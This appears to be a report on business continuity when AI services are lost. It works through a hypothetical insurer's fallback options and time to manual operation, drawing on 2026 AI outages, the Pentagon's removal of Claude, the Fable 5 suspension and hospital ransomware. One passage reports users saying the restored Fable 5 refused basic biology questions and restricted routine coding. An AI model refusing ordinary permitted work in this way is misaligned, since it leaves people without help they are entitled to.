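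| Service | Start | End | Cause the company gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | About 6:25 a.m. | 9:16 a.m. | An infrastructure issue |
| Grok | 6:30 a.m. | 10:05 a.m. | An outage at SpaceXAI's Memphis compute center |
| ChatGPT | 7:43 a.m. | 8:17 a.m. or 9:55 a.m. | A routing error |

Sources give two end times for the ChatGPT outage. An OpenAI spokesperson told WIRED that engineers had put a solution in place by 8:17, but a copy of the company's status updates in Pulsetic's *Elevated errors across ChatGPT and Codex* (2026) shows the incident open until 9:55. Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) treated the later errors as another period of disruption. Ticong (2026), in *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages*, calculated that all three services were affected at once for 93 minutes, from 7:43 to Claude's recovery at 9:16. If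 the routing error was over by 8:17 and the later errors were minor, the worst of the overlap lasted 34 minutes.

The failures were also partial. OpenAI referred to "some users", and Anthropic's updates, preserved in Pulsetic's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026), listed particular versions of its Mythos, Fable and Opus models. By 8:25, only two Opus models still had problems, so a customer who could switch between Claude models could probably have resumed work without a second provider almost an hour before the incident ended.

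Nobody has established a shared cause. The best evidence for a link concerns Claude and Grok, whose problems started within minutes of each other. SpaceXAI apologized to its "impacted compute partners" without naming them. Anthropic leases computing power from SpaceXAI in Memphis but hasn't said whether its infrastructure issue occurred there, according to Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026).

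The case for including ChatGPT is weaker because it failed more than an hour later and for a different stated reason. ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call* mentions speculation that people who had lost Claude and Grok overloaded ChatGPT, but OpenAI hasn't confirmed this. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Cloudflare reported no relevant outages in their infrastructure that day.

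Failures can overlap more often than expected even without a shared cause. If three services are each down 1% of the time, at random moments, all three will be down together for about 30 seconds a year. But if all their outages fall within the same 40 working hours each week, when demand is high and engineers are making changes, each service is down for 4.2% of those hours, and the expected overlap rises to about nine minutes a year. An insurer that multiplies its providers' outage rates will therefore probably underestimate how long they will all be down together, and this is likely to happen when its assessors need the models.

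### Whether a second AI counts as a fallback

Many firms would respond to these figures by arranging a backup AI, either a second provider's model or an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. Both options still rely on AI rather than manual operation, so people disagree about how much protection they give.

The main advantages of a second AI over human assessors are speed and volume. Software can redirect requests within seconds if engineers have set it up in advance, and a capable substitute could process all 2,000 of the insurer's daily claims. People working at the minimum service level would have a backlog of 42,000 claims after 30 days. A second AI is probably also cheaper. Providers often charge by use, so an idle backup costs little beyond setup and testing, whereas assessors need salaries and regular practice. A local model requires servers that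 may sit unused, but no provider can switch it off or change its version without notice.

These advantages depend on preparation. Shelby recommends placing a common interface between the firm's applications and its models, and avoiding features that only one provider offers. Ticong suggests temporarily removing the main model from a workflow to see whether employees can complete the same task through the backup without asking for new access, rebuilding their prompts or waiting for engineers.

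A successful test of switching from provider A to provider B doesn't show whether B could handle the load if A really failed. One insurer's rehearsal adds little traffic to B, but in a real failure thousands of A's customers may move to B within minutes. This is why the unconfirmed speculation about ChatGPT matters. The insurer could ask B for guaranteed capacity, or use a local model, which other firms' traffic can't overload.

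Faults in behavior are harder to escape. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models both got an answer wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies had built them. The models are old, and test questions differ from insurance claims, but the result is a good reason not to assume that a second model will catch the first one's mistakes. Running the model locally doesn't solve this, since an open-weight model may have learned from similar data or from the outputs of the model it replaces. The insurer could run both models on its old claims with agreed settlements and check whether they fail on the same ones.

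The remaining objection is that a second AI does nothing to preserve human skill. It may even speed up the loss, because assessors don't practice during outages that the backup covers. Supporters could reply that a backup gives assessors time to prepare for a longer interruption. That's true if the insurer uses the time that way, but it is under little pressure to do so while claims are still being processed.

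The insurer can resolve much of the disagreement by reporting separate figures for losing a provider and losing all AI. Suppose it tests B as a backup for all six of A's functions. After the switch to B, a failure at A stops none of the insurer's critical functions, down from 60%. A failure of the cloud that A and B share still stops 90%. Adding a tested local model for all ten functions reduces that to zero. But if the insurer has to stop using all AI, it still loses 100% of its critical functions until people take over.

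Which figure matters most depends on why the AI has gone.

| Reason for losing the AI | Second provider | Local open-weight model | People without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short outage at one provider | Good fit | Good fit | Often too slow to help |
| Several providers fail together | Unreliable | Good fit | Useful if the outage lasts |
| One provider closes or loses approval | Good fit | Good fit | Works at lower volume |
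| The main model gives bad answers | Only if it doesn't share the fault | Only if it doesn't share the fault | Good fit |
| A regulator forbids AI for the task | No help | No help | Necessary, unless ordinary software is enough |

The Pentagon's replacement of Claude belongs in the third row because the objection was to one company and other models remained acceptable. The case in the fourth row is the hardest to plan for, because the insurer has to know whether the backup model shares the fault and needs someone who can judge a claim without using either model.

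## Time to manual operation

If a regulator forbids AI in claims assessment, the insurer cannot switch to a backup model, so its claims wait until people take over. Time to manual operation measures that wait, which ends once staff can sustain the minimum of 600 claims a day.

### Starting and stopping the clock

In a sudden outage, time to manual operation starts when the AI stops working, even if nobody notices until later. System logs usually record when this happened. If managers withdraw a system that still works, the time starts when they order staff to stop using it. Nights and weekends count toward the total because customers keep sending claims.

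The end of this period is harder to define. Researchers have the same problem with cars that drive themselves until they need the driver's help. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles on how drivers take back control and finds two common definitions of when manual driving starts. One is the moment the driver is physically ready, for example with hands back on the wheel. The other is the driver's first deliberate input, which researchers generally identify as a steering wheel turn of more than 2 degrees or a brake pedal movement of more than 10%.

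The insurer could likewise stop the clock when its assessors log in, or when they settle their first claim. Either choice would understate the changeover time, since neither event shows that staff can assess 600 claims a day. A stricter rule is to wait until output has stayed at 600 or more claims a day for two full days, then count the changeover as ending at the start of those two days. This delays the result by two days, but it avoids counting the changeover as complete when a team reaches 600 once and then falls back.

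### The five stages

Suppose the insurer suddenly loses all its AI. Its changeover has five stages, and for now the times are its own estimates.

| Stage | What happens at the insurer | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting the problem | Staff notice that claims have stopped coming back with proposed payments | 0.5 |
| Deciding to switch | A manager chooses manual work over waiting for the AI | 1 |
| Calling in staff | Assessors come in from other teams and from home | 4 |
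| Restoring tools, data and access | IT staff reopen the original photographs and bills to assessors and bring back the old forms | 6 |
| Building up | Assessors get faster until they reach 600 claims a day | 12.5 |

In sequence, these add up to 24 hours. But IT staff can restore access while the assessors are still on their way, so only the longer of those two stages counts:

time to manual operation = detect + decide + max(call in, restore) + build up

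This gives 0.5 + 1 + 6 + 12.5 = 20 hours. Calling in assessors faster would save no time, because they would have to wait for their tools. Starting both stages as soon as someone notices the problem, without waiting for the manager's decision, would reduce the total to 19 hours. The build-up can also begin with the first few assessors to arrive. Detection can't overlap with any other stage, because the response can't start until someone notices the problem. Until a drill shows that the overlaps work, 24 hours is the safer planning figure.

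Manual operation may take longer to reach if claims, underwriting and customer service all lose their AI together and need the same IT team. If the team spends six hours on each function, one at a time, the third gets its tools 18 hours after the decision. It reaches its minimum after 32 hours, assuming its other stages take as long as those in claims. A drill that covers only claims assessment would not reveal this delay.

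Allowing one hour for the decision assumes that someone on duty has the authority to make it. The AI safety proposal behind the 72-hour test would have chemical plants write down the triggers for switching in advance and let operators at the console act on them without waiting for a distant AI team. The insurer could adopt a similar rule, such as switching if the AI hasn't returned within an hour. It would sometimes switch unnecessarily, since in a three-hour outage the AI would be back before the assessors arrived. But an unnecessary switch costs some overtime and taxi fares, which is probably less than the cost of a manager waiting a whole day for news from the supplier.

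### What the delay costs

Suppose the insurer is without AI for 72 hours and assesses nothing on the first day. Over the three days, 6,000 claims arrive and staff assess 1,200 on the second and third days, so 4,800 are waiting when the AI returns. If the insurer can then process 2,500 claims a day while 2,000 new ones arrive, the queue shrinks by 500 a day and takes 9.6 days to clear. Customers therefore face delays until almost 13 days after the interruption began.

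The general calculation is:

backlog = a × D − m × (D − T)

days to clear = backlog ÷ (c − a)

Here a is the number of claims arriving each day, D the number of days without AI, T the time to manual operation in days, m the number of claims people assess each day after the changeover, and c the daily capacity once the AI is back. The formula holds when the interruption lasts longer than the changeover. It is slightly pessimistic because it leaves out the claims staff would finish during the build-up. If their output rose steadily over the 12.5 hours, they would assess about 156 claims in that time.

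The insurer can also use the formula to compare improvements. Cutting the changeover from 24 hours to 20 removes 100 claims from the backlog and shortens the catch-up by about five hours. Raising manual output from 600 claims a day to 900 removes 600 claims and shortens the catch-up by more than a day. Raising capacity after the AI's return from 2,500 claims a day to 3,000 halves the catch-up to 4.8 days. Of these three changes, the faster changeover shortens the catch-up least. It matters much more to a family whose house has flooded, so the insurer may want to measure the time to its first urgent payments separately.

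### Why one number is not enough

Two teams might both take 24 hours to reach the minimum. The first assesses no claims until then. The second starts at the sixth hour at a rate of 500 claims a day, which gradually rises to 600 by the end of the day. Both teams report the same time, even though the second has assessed at least 375 more claims.

A curve of output over time makes the difference visible. According to *Do we practice what we preach?* (2024), such performance curves are the most popular way of presenting the outcome of a disruption in infrastructure protection. *Causal resilience curves* (2023), which deals with disruptions to metro services, sorts the measures that summarize a curve into four groups. The insurer's 72 hours give an example of each:

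- Magnitude is how far output falls. It drops from 2,000 claims a day to zero and then recovers to 600.
- Duration is the time between two points on the curve, such as the 24 hours to manual operation.
- The integral is the area between the curve and normal output. Here it equals the backlog of 4,800 claims, because as many claims arrive each day as the insurer normally assesses.
- Rate is how quickly output changes. During the build-up, the daily rate rises by 48 claims every hour.

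#### The range across drills

A single drill also doesn't show how much the time varies. The University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017) reports that drivers in simulations by the university's engineers needed between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to take control in non-critical conditions. The engineers urged designers to consider this range and not only the average. Liang and colleagues add that takeover times are typically skewed, with some drivers needing much longer than the average, so a system built around the mean gives them too little time.

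Suppose five of the insurer's drills take 18, 20, 21, 23 and 38 hours. The mean is 24 hours, but four of the drills were faster and one was far slower. The insurer should report all five times and find out what happened in the slow drill. It can also draw the five curves on one chart. Even so, five drills provide little evidence about rare failures. If three changeovers in ten would miss a deadline, there is still a 17% chance that all five drills would meet it.

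#### Errors and endurance

People can easily act faster if they accept more mistakes. Liang and colleagues cite evidence that drivers under tight deadlines take over quickly but badly. If 10% of the insurer's manual assessments are wrong and staff have to redo them, 600 assessments yield only 540 finished claims. The team would need to make about 667 assessments a day to meet the minimum. To measure the error rate, the insurer can test assessors on old claims with agreed settlements, just as it can test a model.

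*Network resilience* (2020) describes a definition of resilience as the probability that performance loss and recovery time both stay within acceptable maximums. If an insurer runs five drills and all finish on time, but the fastest produces too many errors, the insurer has passed four of the five.

Staff may also reach the minimum but be unable to sustain it. Assessors working overtime might process 600 claims a day for a week, then drop to 450 as they tire. People would still be working by hand, but the function would no longer be running by the insurer's own definition. The insurer should report how many days it can sustain 600, which depends on how many qualified people it can rotate. Its estimate should also reserve some staff capacity for the catch-up, when the same people may have to help process 2,500 claims a day.

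### Comparing the time needed with the time available

Whether 24 hours is fast enough depends on how long the insurer has. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) faced a similar question after a 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant damaged the cables of safety systems that were supposed to back each other up. It then required plants to separate such systems with barriers or distance, but some plants relied instead on workers walking to the equipment during a fire and operating it by hand. The NRC's *Demonstrating the Feasibility and Reliability of Operator Manual Actions* (NUREG-1852, 2007) gives a method for judging whether those workers would be fast enough.

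The method has four steps:

1. Calculate the time available, which runs from the cue for an action until harm occurs if nobody acts. The calculation has to allow for uncertainty in the event itself, such as whether the fire spreads quickly or slowly.
2. Estimate the time needed to diagnose the problem and carry out the action, and check the estimate with a timed demonstration.
3. Compare the two.
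4. Allow extra time for whatever could slow people down in a real fire but didn't in the demonstration.

An action that passes the first three steps is feasible, meaning that people can do it in time. A crew that succeeds in one attempt out of three has shown that the action is feasible. The fourth step tests whether it is also reliable, which requires that different crews can repeat it in time under varying conditions, with a high success rate.

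Suppose the insurer's impact tolerance allows claims assessment to stay below the minimum service level for 48 hours. In a newer method from 2022, the NRC calculates the time available by taking the total window and subtracting the delay before people receive the cue. The insurer's staff notice the failure after half an hour, so they have 47.5 hours left. The remaining four stages take 23.5 hours in sequence, so the changeover is feasible in theory.

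#### How much extra time to allow

The NRC lists several reasons a real event may take longer than a demonstration. Doors may be locked and radios may fail. Smoke and noise are hard to reproduce safely, and some people cope with stress better than others. In 2004, six experts worked through example fires to estimate how much time such problems would add. For one 24-minute sequence, in which two workers protect a cooling system, their estimates implied increases of 25% to about 100%. The experts eventually agreed that the time available should be at least twice the demonstrated time.

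By that standard, the insurer needs 47 hours and has 47.5, so it passes. If the AI fails on a Friday night and nobody notices for ten hours, about 38 hours remain, which is enough for the changeover but not for the full margin.

The factor of two is a judgment about fires, and the NRC explicitly doesn't treat it as a fixed rule. A search for data to support it found little. Liang and colleagues found a more generous margin for drivers. The time budgets recommended in earlier studies exceeded the takeover times in those studies by an average of 6 seconds, and the average takeover took 2.65 seconds. Much of the difference probably comes from when timing stops. Their takeover ends at the driver's first deliberate input, so the buffer also has to cover steering around the obstacle, whereas the NRC's demonstration runs until the action is complete.

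The NRC also accepts a smaller margin when a demonstration is more realistic, because less uncertainty remains. If an insurer has run five surprise drills with different teams, its results already include some of the variation that the doubling is meant to allow for. Doubling its slowest result, 38 hours, would count part of that variation twice.

Another approach is to treat the times as probability distributions. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (2024) warns that single estimates can mask differences between crews and conditions. *Use of Expert Elicitation Guidance to Inform a Small-Scale Knowledge Judgment Application* (Coles, Baweja and Jefferson, 2024) describes work on estimating the probability that the time required exceeds the time available. In one worked example, the NRC compares a bell curve of times needed with a fixed 60 seconds available. A bell curve is symmetrical,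 so it may understate the slow cases if changeover times are as skewed as drivers' takeover times.

The insurer could model changeover times with a lognormal distribution, a standard curve with a long tail of slow cases. If half of its changeovers take less than 24 hours and about two thirds take between 16 and 36, roughly 4% would exceed 48 hours. If the median is the same but the times vary more, with two thirds between 13 and 44 hours, about 12% would. Allowing twice the typical time therefore gives much less protection when changeover times vary widely.

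#### Demonstrating the result

Estimates made at a desk can be badly wrong. The NRC reports an extreme case in which people expected a complex set of actions to take 30 minutes, but a fairly realistic demonstration took nearly 90. An error of the same proportion would turn the insurer's 24 hours into nearly 72.

The NRC wants a randomly chosen, established crew to demonstrate each action at least once, with the minimum number of staff on duty. Plants may not limit the choice to the crews that trained most recently. Tools stay where they normally are, and if valve handles at the plant tend to be stiff, nobody loosens them beforehand. People should start from where they would typically be, even if that is the far side of the plant. Observers time everything, including the diagnosis. One demonstration can cover several similar actions, but demonstrations of complex actions need to be repeated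 periodically.

For the insurer, this means switching off the AI without warning the claims team or having IT staff prepare logins the day before, perhaps in a thinly staffed week in August. The insurer can use a copy of the day's claims to avoid delaying real customers. If the drill leaves something out, such as the surge in calls from worried customers, the insurer estimates the delay it would cause and adds it to the measured time.

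An action should get more analysis when the time it takes is close to the time available. One plant's evaluation, *Post-Fire Safe Shutdown Operator Manual Actions*, runs to 98 pages and includes photographs of the equipment and sketches of the fire areas. But the NRC expects a simple analysis to be enough when an action is straightforward and people have hours to spare. If a demonstration fails, the plant can change the procedure, for example by assigning more people, or it can install better protection instead of relying on manual action.

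#### Setting a target

The proposal for chemical plants also sets a target. A plant unit would have to be demonstrably stable under manual control, within prescribed limits, no more than 30 minutes after losing its AI. The proposal illustrates this with an exercise about a distillation column, in which participants first assume they need 15 to 30 minutes and then realize they could need considerably longer. Because the exercise is hypothetical, it provides no evidence of how long a real plant would take.

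A thirty-minute target would make no sense for the insurer, which needs that long just to notice the problem. A chemical plant also has independent safety systems that can bring a unit to a safe state within seconds, and the NRC's method likewise covers safe reactor shutdown. Neither requires people to keep up production by hand. A safe shutdown would not be enough for the insurer, because claims would go unpaid. The insurer should work back from its own impact tolerance, using a factor of two, to get a target of about 24 hours.

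### How the reason for withdrawal changes the figure

The insurer's time to manual operation differs for each way it could lose its AI. The table adds up the time taken by each successive stage for three of them.

| Stage, in hours | Sudden outage | Planned exit | Distrusted system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting and deciding | 1.5 | Before the clock starts | Before the clock starts |
| Stopping the AI | 0 | 0 | 2 |
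| Calling in staff | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Restoring tools, data and access | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Checking records and procedures | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Building up | 12.5 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| Total | 24 | 12.5 | 34.5 |

#### Planned exits

With a month's notice from a supplier, the insurer can have its assessors and their tools ready by the AI's last day, so the only remaining delay is the time the assessors take to build up to 600 claims a day. If they practice until they reach that rate while the AI is still running, the time to manual operation falls to zero. This is a real achievement, but it is little help in estimating the recovery time after a sudden outage. The insurer should report the weeks of preparation alongside the zero and keep a separate figure for losing the AI without notice.

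The preparation may also not be finished in time. The NRC distinguishes preventive actions, which workers take as soon as they know there is a fire, from reactive ones, which respond to equipment that has already malfunctioned. It warns that a fire may damage equipment before workers finish the preventive actions, so procedures have to cover that case too. Similarly, a supplier that is closing a product might let it deteriorate before the final date, and the insurer would then have to switch early with only half its assessors trained.

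#### Systems that the insurer no longer trusts

Distrust of the AI slows the changeover because the AI may have produced the material that people now need. The insurer's intake model writes a summary of every claim, and the insurer's staff may also have used AI to draft the manual procedures. If managers withdrew the AI because its output was wrong, assessors can't work from the files without checking them first.

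Nuclear operators face a similar problem when a fire makes their instruments give false readings. The NRC wants them to have other instruments to compare, or a colleague who can go and look at the equipment. It also notes that one faulty signal can feed several displays, which may then show matching readings that look normal. The insurer has the same problem if the claim summary and the fraud notes both draw on the intake model. Assessors should compare the summary and notes with material the AI has not altered, such as the customer's original form and photographs.

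Some of these checks are needed only once, such as comparing the manual procedures and price lists with versions from before the AI, for which the table allows ten hours. Others must be repeated for every claim. If reading the original documents makes each assessment take 25% longer, a team that could assess 600 claims a day can assess only 480. Without more people, it would never reach the minimum, so its time to manual operation would have no end point.

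Stopping the AI may take time as well. Leach reports that several security chiefs tested their kill switches and found that some AI services couldn't stop immediately and needed a series of isolation steps. Until the insurer completes those steps, a model might keep approving payments while assessors work on the same claims.

The times in the table start from the order to withdraw the AI, so they exclude the period when the AI was wrong and nobody knew. The insurer should record that period separately. If the assessment model was faulty for ten days, it handled 20,000 claims in that time, and reopening 5% of them would add 1,000 to the queue.

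Validation also slows the return to AI. Leach writes that "a system brought back online before its behavior is validated is not recovered," and he wants separate recovery objectives for restoring a service and for being able to trust it. Suppose the insurer's engineers repair the models in three days but need two more to validate them. If manual work starts after 34.5 hours, the backlog is about 7,860 claims at the end of the fifth day. The reopened claims bring it to about 8,860, which the insurer needs almost 18 days to clear at 500 a day.

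## What real losses of AI and computer systems show

Real losses give a better idea than the insurer's 24-hour estimate or a drill of how long an interruption can last and how much work people get done during it. Even a surprise drill ends when managers decide it should. But in most of the AI losses of 2026, organizations replaced one AI with another. The evidence on working without AI comes mainly from studies of individuals, and from hospitals and companies that lost their ordinary computer systems.

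| What people lost | What took over | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| Claude at the Pentagon, from March 2026 | Mostly other AI models, with some work in Excel | Intended to be permanent |
| Two Anthropic models, June 2026 | Probably other AI models | 19 days |
| ChatGPT in Italy, 2023 | Unaided work and ways around the block | 4 weeks |
| AI tools in a diary study, 2026 | Unaided work | 4 working days |
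| Hospital computer systems | Paper | Days to months |
| Shipping and factory computer systems | Manual work, or nothing | Days to weeks |

### The Pentagon's removal of Claude

In early March 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after a dispute over the limits the company wanted on military use of its models. The Pentagon and its contractors had six months to stop using Claude, according to a Reuters report in Air Force Times. The exit was planned, and six months is far more notice than most suppliers give.

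Claude was the first AI model approved for the military's classified networks. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* reports that it was the only large language model publicly known to run on them until shortly before the order. If it was the only one, the provider concentration index for language models on those networks was 1, the highest possible value.

#### Estimates from minutes to 18 months

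Estimates of how long the replacement would take varied widely. A source close to Palantir, which hosts Claude on the military's secure networks, told Scientific American that swapping the model itself is simple, and the magazine put the time at minutes. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, expected to need more than a month just to start moving away from the Anthropic products used in operations in Iran, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). Joe Saunders, who runs the contractor RunSafe Security, told Reuters that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months.

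These estimates cover different parts of the replacement work. Installing a model is quick, but developers had used Claude Code to build prompts and workflows for Palantir's Maven Smart System, a platform for intelligence analysis and weapons targeting. Palantir had to rebuild parts of the software, and replacement systems had to pass a security review. An organization that reports a replacement time should therefore state which of these steps that time includes.

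The longest estimates would be a serious problem for the insurer. If a supplier gave six months' notice and a replacement needed 12 months for approval, people would have to process claims for the other six months. If they processed 600 of the 2,000 claims arriving each day, about 252,000 would pile up, more than four months of normal work. The insurer set its minimum service level for short interruptions, and it would need many more assessors to get through one this long.

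#### What staff did

One official told Reuters that staff were now doing some of Claude's tasks manually, including searching large datasets, with tools such as Excel. The official gave no number of queries, time per query or error rate, so the example shows only that staff could still do at least one of the tasks. They probably still remembered how, since Claude had been on classified networks only since late 2024.

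A Pentagon technologist said that some other staff were "slow-rolling" the replacement of Claude because they were still using it to build automated workflows. A chief information officer at a federal agency also planned to delay, betting that the government and Anthropic would settle. Contractors had to consider whether to remove Claude in a way that would let them restore it quickly. The Marine Corps decided sooner, with Colonel Arlon Smith saying on March 20 that it would not use Claude within Maven (Rozouvan and Barton, *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs*).

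The insurer's estimate for a distrusted system allows two hours for stopping the AI, which assumes that everyone wants it stopped. If assessors like the model and expect it back, some may keep using it for weeks. The insurer can check for this in its logs of AI model calls, and should record the date of the last call as well as the date of the order to stop.

Contractors also had to find out where they used Claude. *封殺速度加快，美空軍內部下令全面移除 Anthropic 期限比五角大廈還早* (TechNews, 2026) reports that the Air Force Research Laboratory told its contractors to find and remove every Anthropic product by September 1, earlier than the Pentagon's own deadline. Contractors with an up-to-date dependency map could start removing Claude at once, while others had to spend part of that time searching.

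#### The result after six months

On September 10, about a week after the six months ended, Under Secretary of Defense Emil Michael said that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other models. Maven had moved months earlier, and he expected the rest to move by the end of September, as Vincent reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026).

This was much faster than 12 to 18 months, probably partly because much of the work involved putting a new model into an existing system, while Saunders was talking about replacing the system. The Pentagon also had a willing supplier in OpenAI, which announced within hours of the blacklisting that it had a deal to put its models on classified networks. Still, 90% is a rough figure from an official with an interest in the move looking successful. He didn't say whether it referred to systems, users or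 queries.

Organizations that had delayed their exit gained some hope on August 27, when Judge Rita Lin struck down the Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic. Her ruling still left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude, as Popular AI's *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (2026) explains. A federal appeals court upheld the blacklisting on September 25, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). An organization that planned its exit around the litigation might have changed course twice in a month.

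#### Less reliance on one company, but not on AI

Michael called the Pentagon's reliance on a single model a mistake, and his remedy was to have several. Vincent (2026) reports in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* that on August 31 the Pentagon added Grok and ChatGPT to GenAI.mil, its AI portal for staff, which already had Google's Gemini. One official who uses the portal told Vincent that staff must run a piece of work through AI at least once before bringing it in.

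The Pentagon therefore probably reduced how much it would lose if its largest AI provider became unavailable, without reducing the number of functions that would stop if all AI became unavailable. That number may even have risen. A dashboard that tracked only provider concentration would still show an improvement.

Replacing one AI with another can also reduce output and quality. A second official reported getting as much done in 20 minutes with Claude at home as in four hours on government systems, where staff couldn't build AI agents or use the portal inside their email. This is one person's impression, but a twelvefold difference is large enough to justify testing a replacement on real work before relying on it.

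Quality may suffer after a switch because staff have learned where the old model tends to go wrong. Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown University researcher and former Pentagon official, told Scientific American that people could trust the replacement too readily at first. They would keep checking for Claude's typical mistakes while the new model made different ones. The insurer could raise its daily test from 20 old claims to, say, 100 for the first few weeks after any switch.

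### Nineteen days without Anthropic's most advanced models

At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on June 12, 2026, Anthropic received a US export control order that barred foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The company disabled both models for all customers to make sure it complied. Its other models remained available, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

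Customers had essentially no notice. devtake's *Days after opening Fable 5 to the public* reports that Vercel, whose gateway gives developers access to many companies' models, suspended Fable 5 for all users and said it didn't know if or when access would return. Customers couldn't tell whether to wait, as in an ordinary outage, or to start replacing the model permanently. A maximum waiting time set in advance is most useful in this situation.

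The available public accounts cover complaints and the reactions of platforms, but not how many customers switched models, how long switching took or whether anyone did the work by hand. Most customers probably used an older Claude model or a competitor's. Fable 5 had been on general release for only three days, so few organizations could have come to depend on it, and nearly everyone would have remembered how they worked the week before.

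The case is more useful for comparing fallbacks. Suppose the insurer had been using Fable 5 to assess claims and could fall back only on people. If it took 24 hours to reach manual operation and then processed 600 claims a day, it would have 27,200 claims waiting after 19 days and would need about 54 more days to clear them. If instead an older model could handle the full volume and engineers needed four hours to switch to it, only about 330 claims would be waiting, and the insurer could clear them in less than a day. For losses of this kind, the time needed to switch models matters far more than the time needed to reach manual operation, and the insurer should measure the two separately.

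The models came back in stages, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*. The government allowed selected government organizations to use Mythos 5 on June 26 and lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on June 30. Anthropic restored Fable 5 on its own platforms on July 1, and customers who used it through Amazon, Google or Microsoft got it back soon afterward. An insurer that bought the model through one of these cloud companies would have been without it slightly longer than a direct customer.

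The restored Fable 5 also behaved differently. Anthropic had added safeguards that blocked some cybersecurity requests and sent them to the less capable Opus 4.8. Some users reported that coding tasks were more restricted and that the model refused basic biology questions. Anthropic acknowledged that some routine coding requests would go to Opus 4.8. Such changes might not affect a claims department's work, but the department would have to test the model again on old claims to find out.

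### People who lost ChatGPT

In an older case, many people in Italy lost ChatGPT at the same time. At the end of March 2023, the country's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data through ChatGPT, and OpenAI blocked the service there until April 28. ChatGPT was only four months old, so the people in the studies below had not used it for long and relied on it fairly lightly. It was also much weaker than today's tools.

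In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) compared the hourly output of more than 8,000 professional users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, in Italy and other European countries. The Italians' output fell by around 50% in the first two business days of Italy's ChatGPT ban, a loss of about one day's work per developer, and then recovered.

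Two days may not be the true time to manual operation. The same paper found a significant increase in the use of tools for getting around internet blocks, so some developers may have recovered because they had ChatGPT back. Coding assistants such as GitHub Copilot also remained available. An AI-off drill has the same problem if staff secretly use AI on their phones.

*The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), a later paper by the same researchers, got a different result from more data, the daily output of more than 36,000 GitHub users. Less experienced users in Italy produced more and better code for a short time after the ban, while experienced users became less productive on routine tasks. Perhaps beginners had been losing time to ChatGPT's mistakes. A single average for the whole workforce would have hidden these opposite effects, so the insurer should report drill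 results for new and experienced assessors separately.

*Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) compared the stock returns of Italian firms during Italy's ban on ChatGPT. Firms with more exposure to generative AI had returns about 9% lower than less exposed firms. That seems a large effect for the loss of a chatbot released only four months earlier. Returns reflect what investors expected as well as anything that happened inside the firms, so the result is weak evidence of whether staff could do the work.

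A diary study published in March 2026 by KAIST, a South Korean university, is closer to a drill. Ten heavy users of AI recorded four working days without it. They underestimated how long tasks would take and postponed some of them. The study was too small to give a reliable rate for either problem and too short to show whether the participants would have adapted.

Both problems could still distort the insurer's figures. If assessors also underestimate how long unaided work takes, the 12.5-hour estimate for building up to 600 claims a day is probably too low. Postponement could make a drill look better than it was. For example, assessors could reach 600 a day for several days by settling claims for broken windscreens and setting aside every large fire claim, while the customers with the biggest losses waited. The insurer can prevent this by having assessors take claims in order of arrival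 or urgency, and by counting the ones they put off.

### Hospitals that went back to paper

Ransomware, which encrypts an organization's files so that attackers can demand payment to unlock them, has forced many hospitals to work without computers. The attack on Ireland's national health service, the HSE, is one of the best documented because the HSE commissioned a public review from PwC, *Conti cyber attack on the HSE* (2021). On May 14, 2021, the HSE switched off all its IT systems to contain the attack, and staff across the country went back to pen and paper.

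The attackers handed over a decryption key within a week, but the HSE took until September 21, more than four months after the attack, to restore 1,075 of its 1,087 applications. PwC found that staff lost time during the response because the organization hadn't planned for an event of this size. Many services returned well before September, but the case shows that the last parts of a recovery can take months when thousands of systems go down together. A two-day drill wouldn't show whether the insurer's assessors could keep going for that long.

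*Hacked to Pieces?* (McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay, 2023) studied ransomware attacks on US hospitals from 2016 to 2021. The number of patients treated fell by 17 to 25% in the first week of an attack. Among Medicare patients who were already in the hospital when an attack began, deaths rose from about 3 in 100 to about 4 in 100. The researchers estimated that the attacks killed between 42 and 67 Medicare patients over the period.

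The WannaCry attack on hospitals in England in May 2017 seems to have done less damage. *A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS* (Ghafur et al., 2019) found that infected hospitals admitted 6% fewer patients a day and that deaths didn't increase. WannaCry lasted about a week, and some hospitals lost only part of their equipment, so the two results don't necessarily conflict. In the American hospitals, most of the usual patients still got treatment but more of them died, a kind of harm that a drill would miss if it counted only finished claims.

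Some of the harm falls on other organizations. In May 2021, ransomware hit a group of hospitals in San Diego. *Ransomware Attack Associated With Disruptions at Adjacent Emergency Departments in the US* (Dameff, Tully and colleagues, 2023) compares the four weeks of the attack with the four weeks before at two nearby emergency departments that weren't attacked. Ambulance arrivals there rose from 1,741 to 2,354, and the median wait rose from 21 minutes to 31. The number of patients who left without seeing a doctor more than doubled, from 158 to 360.

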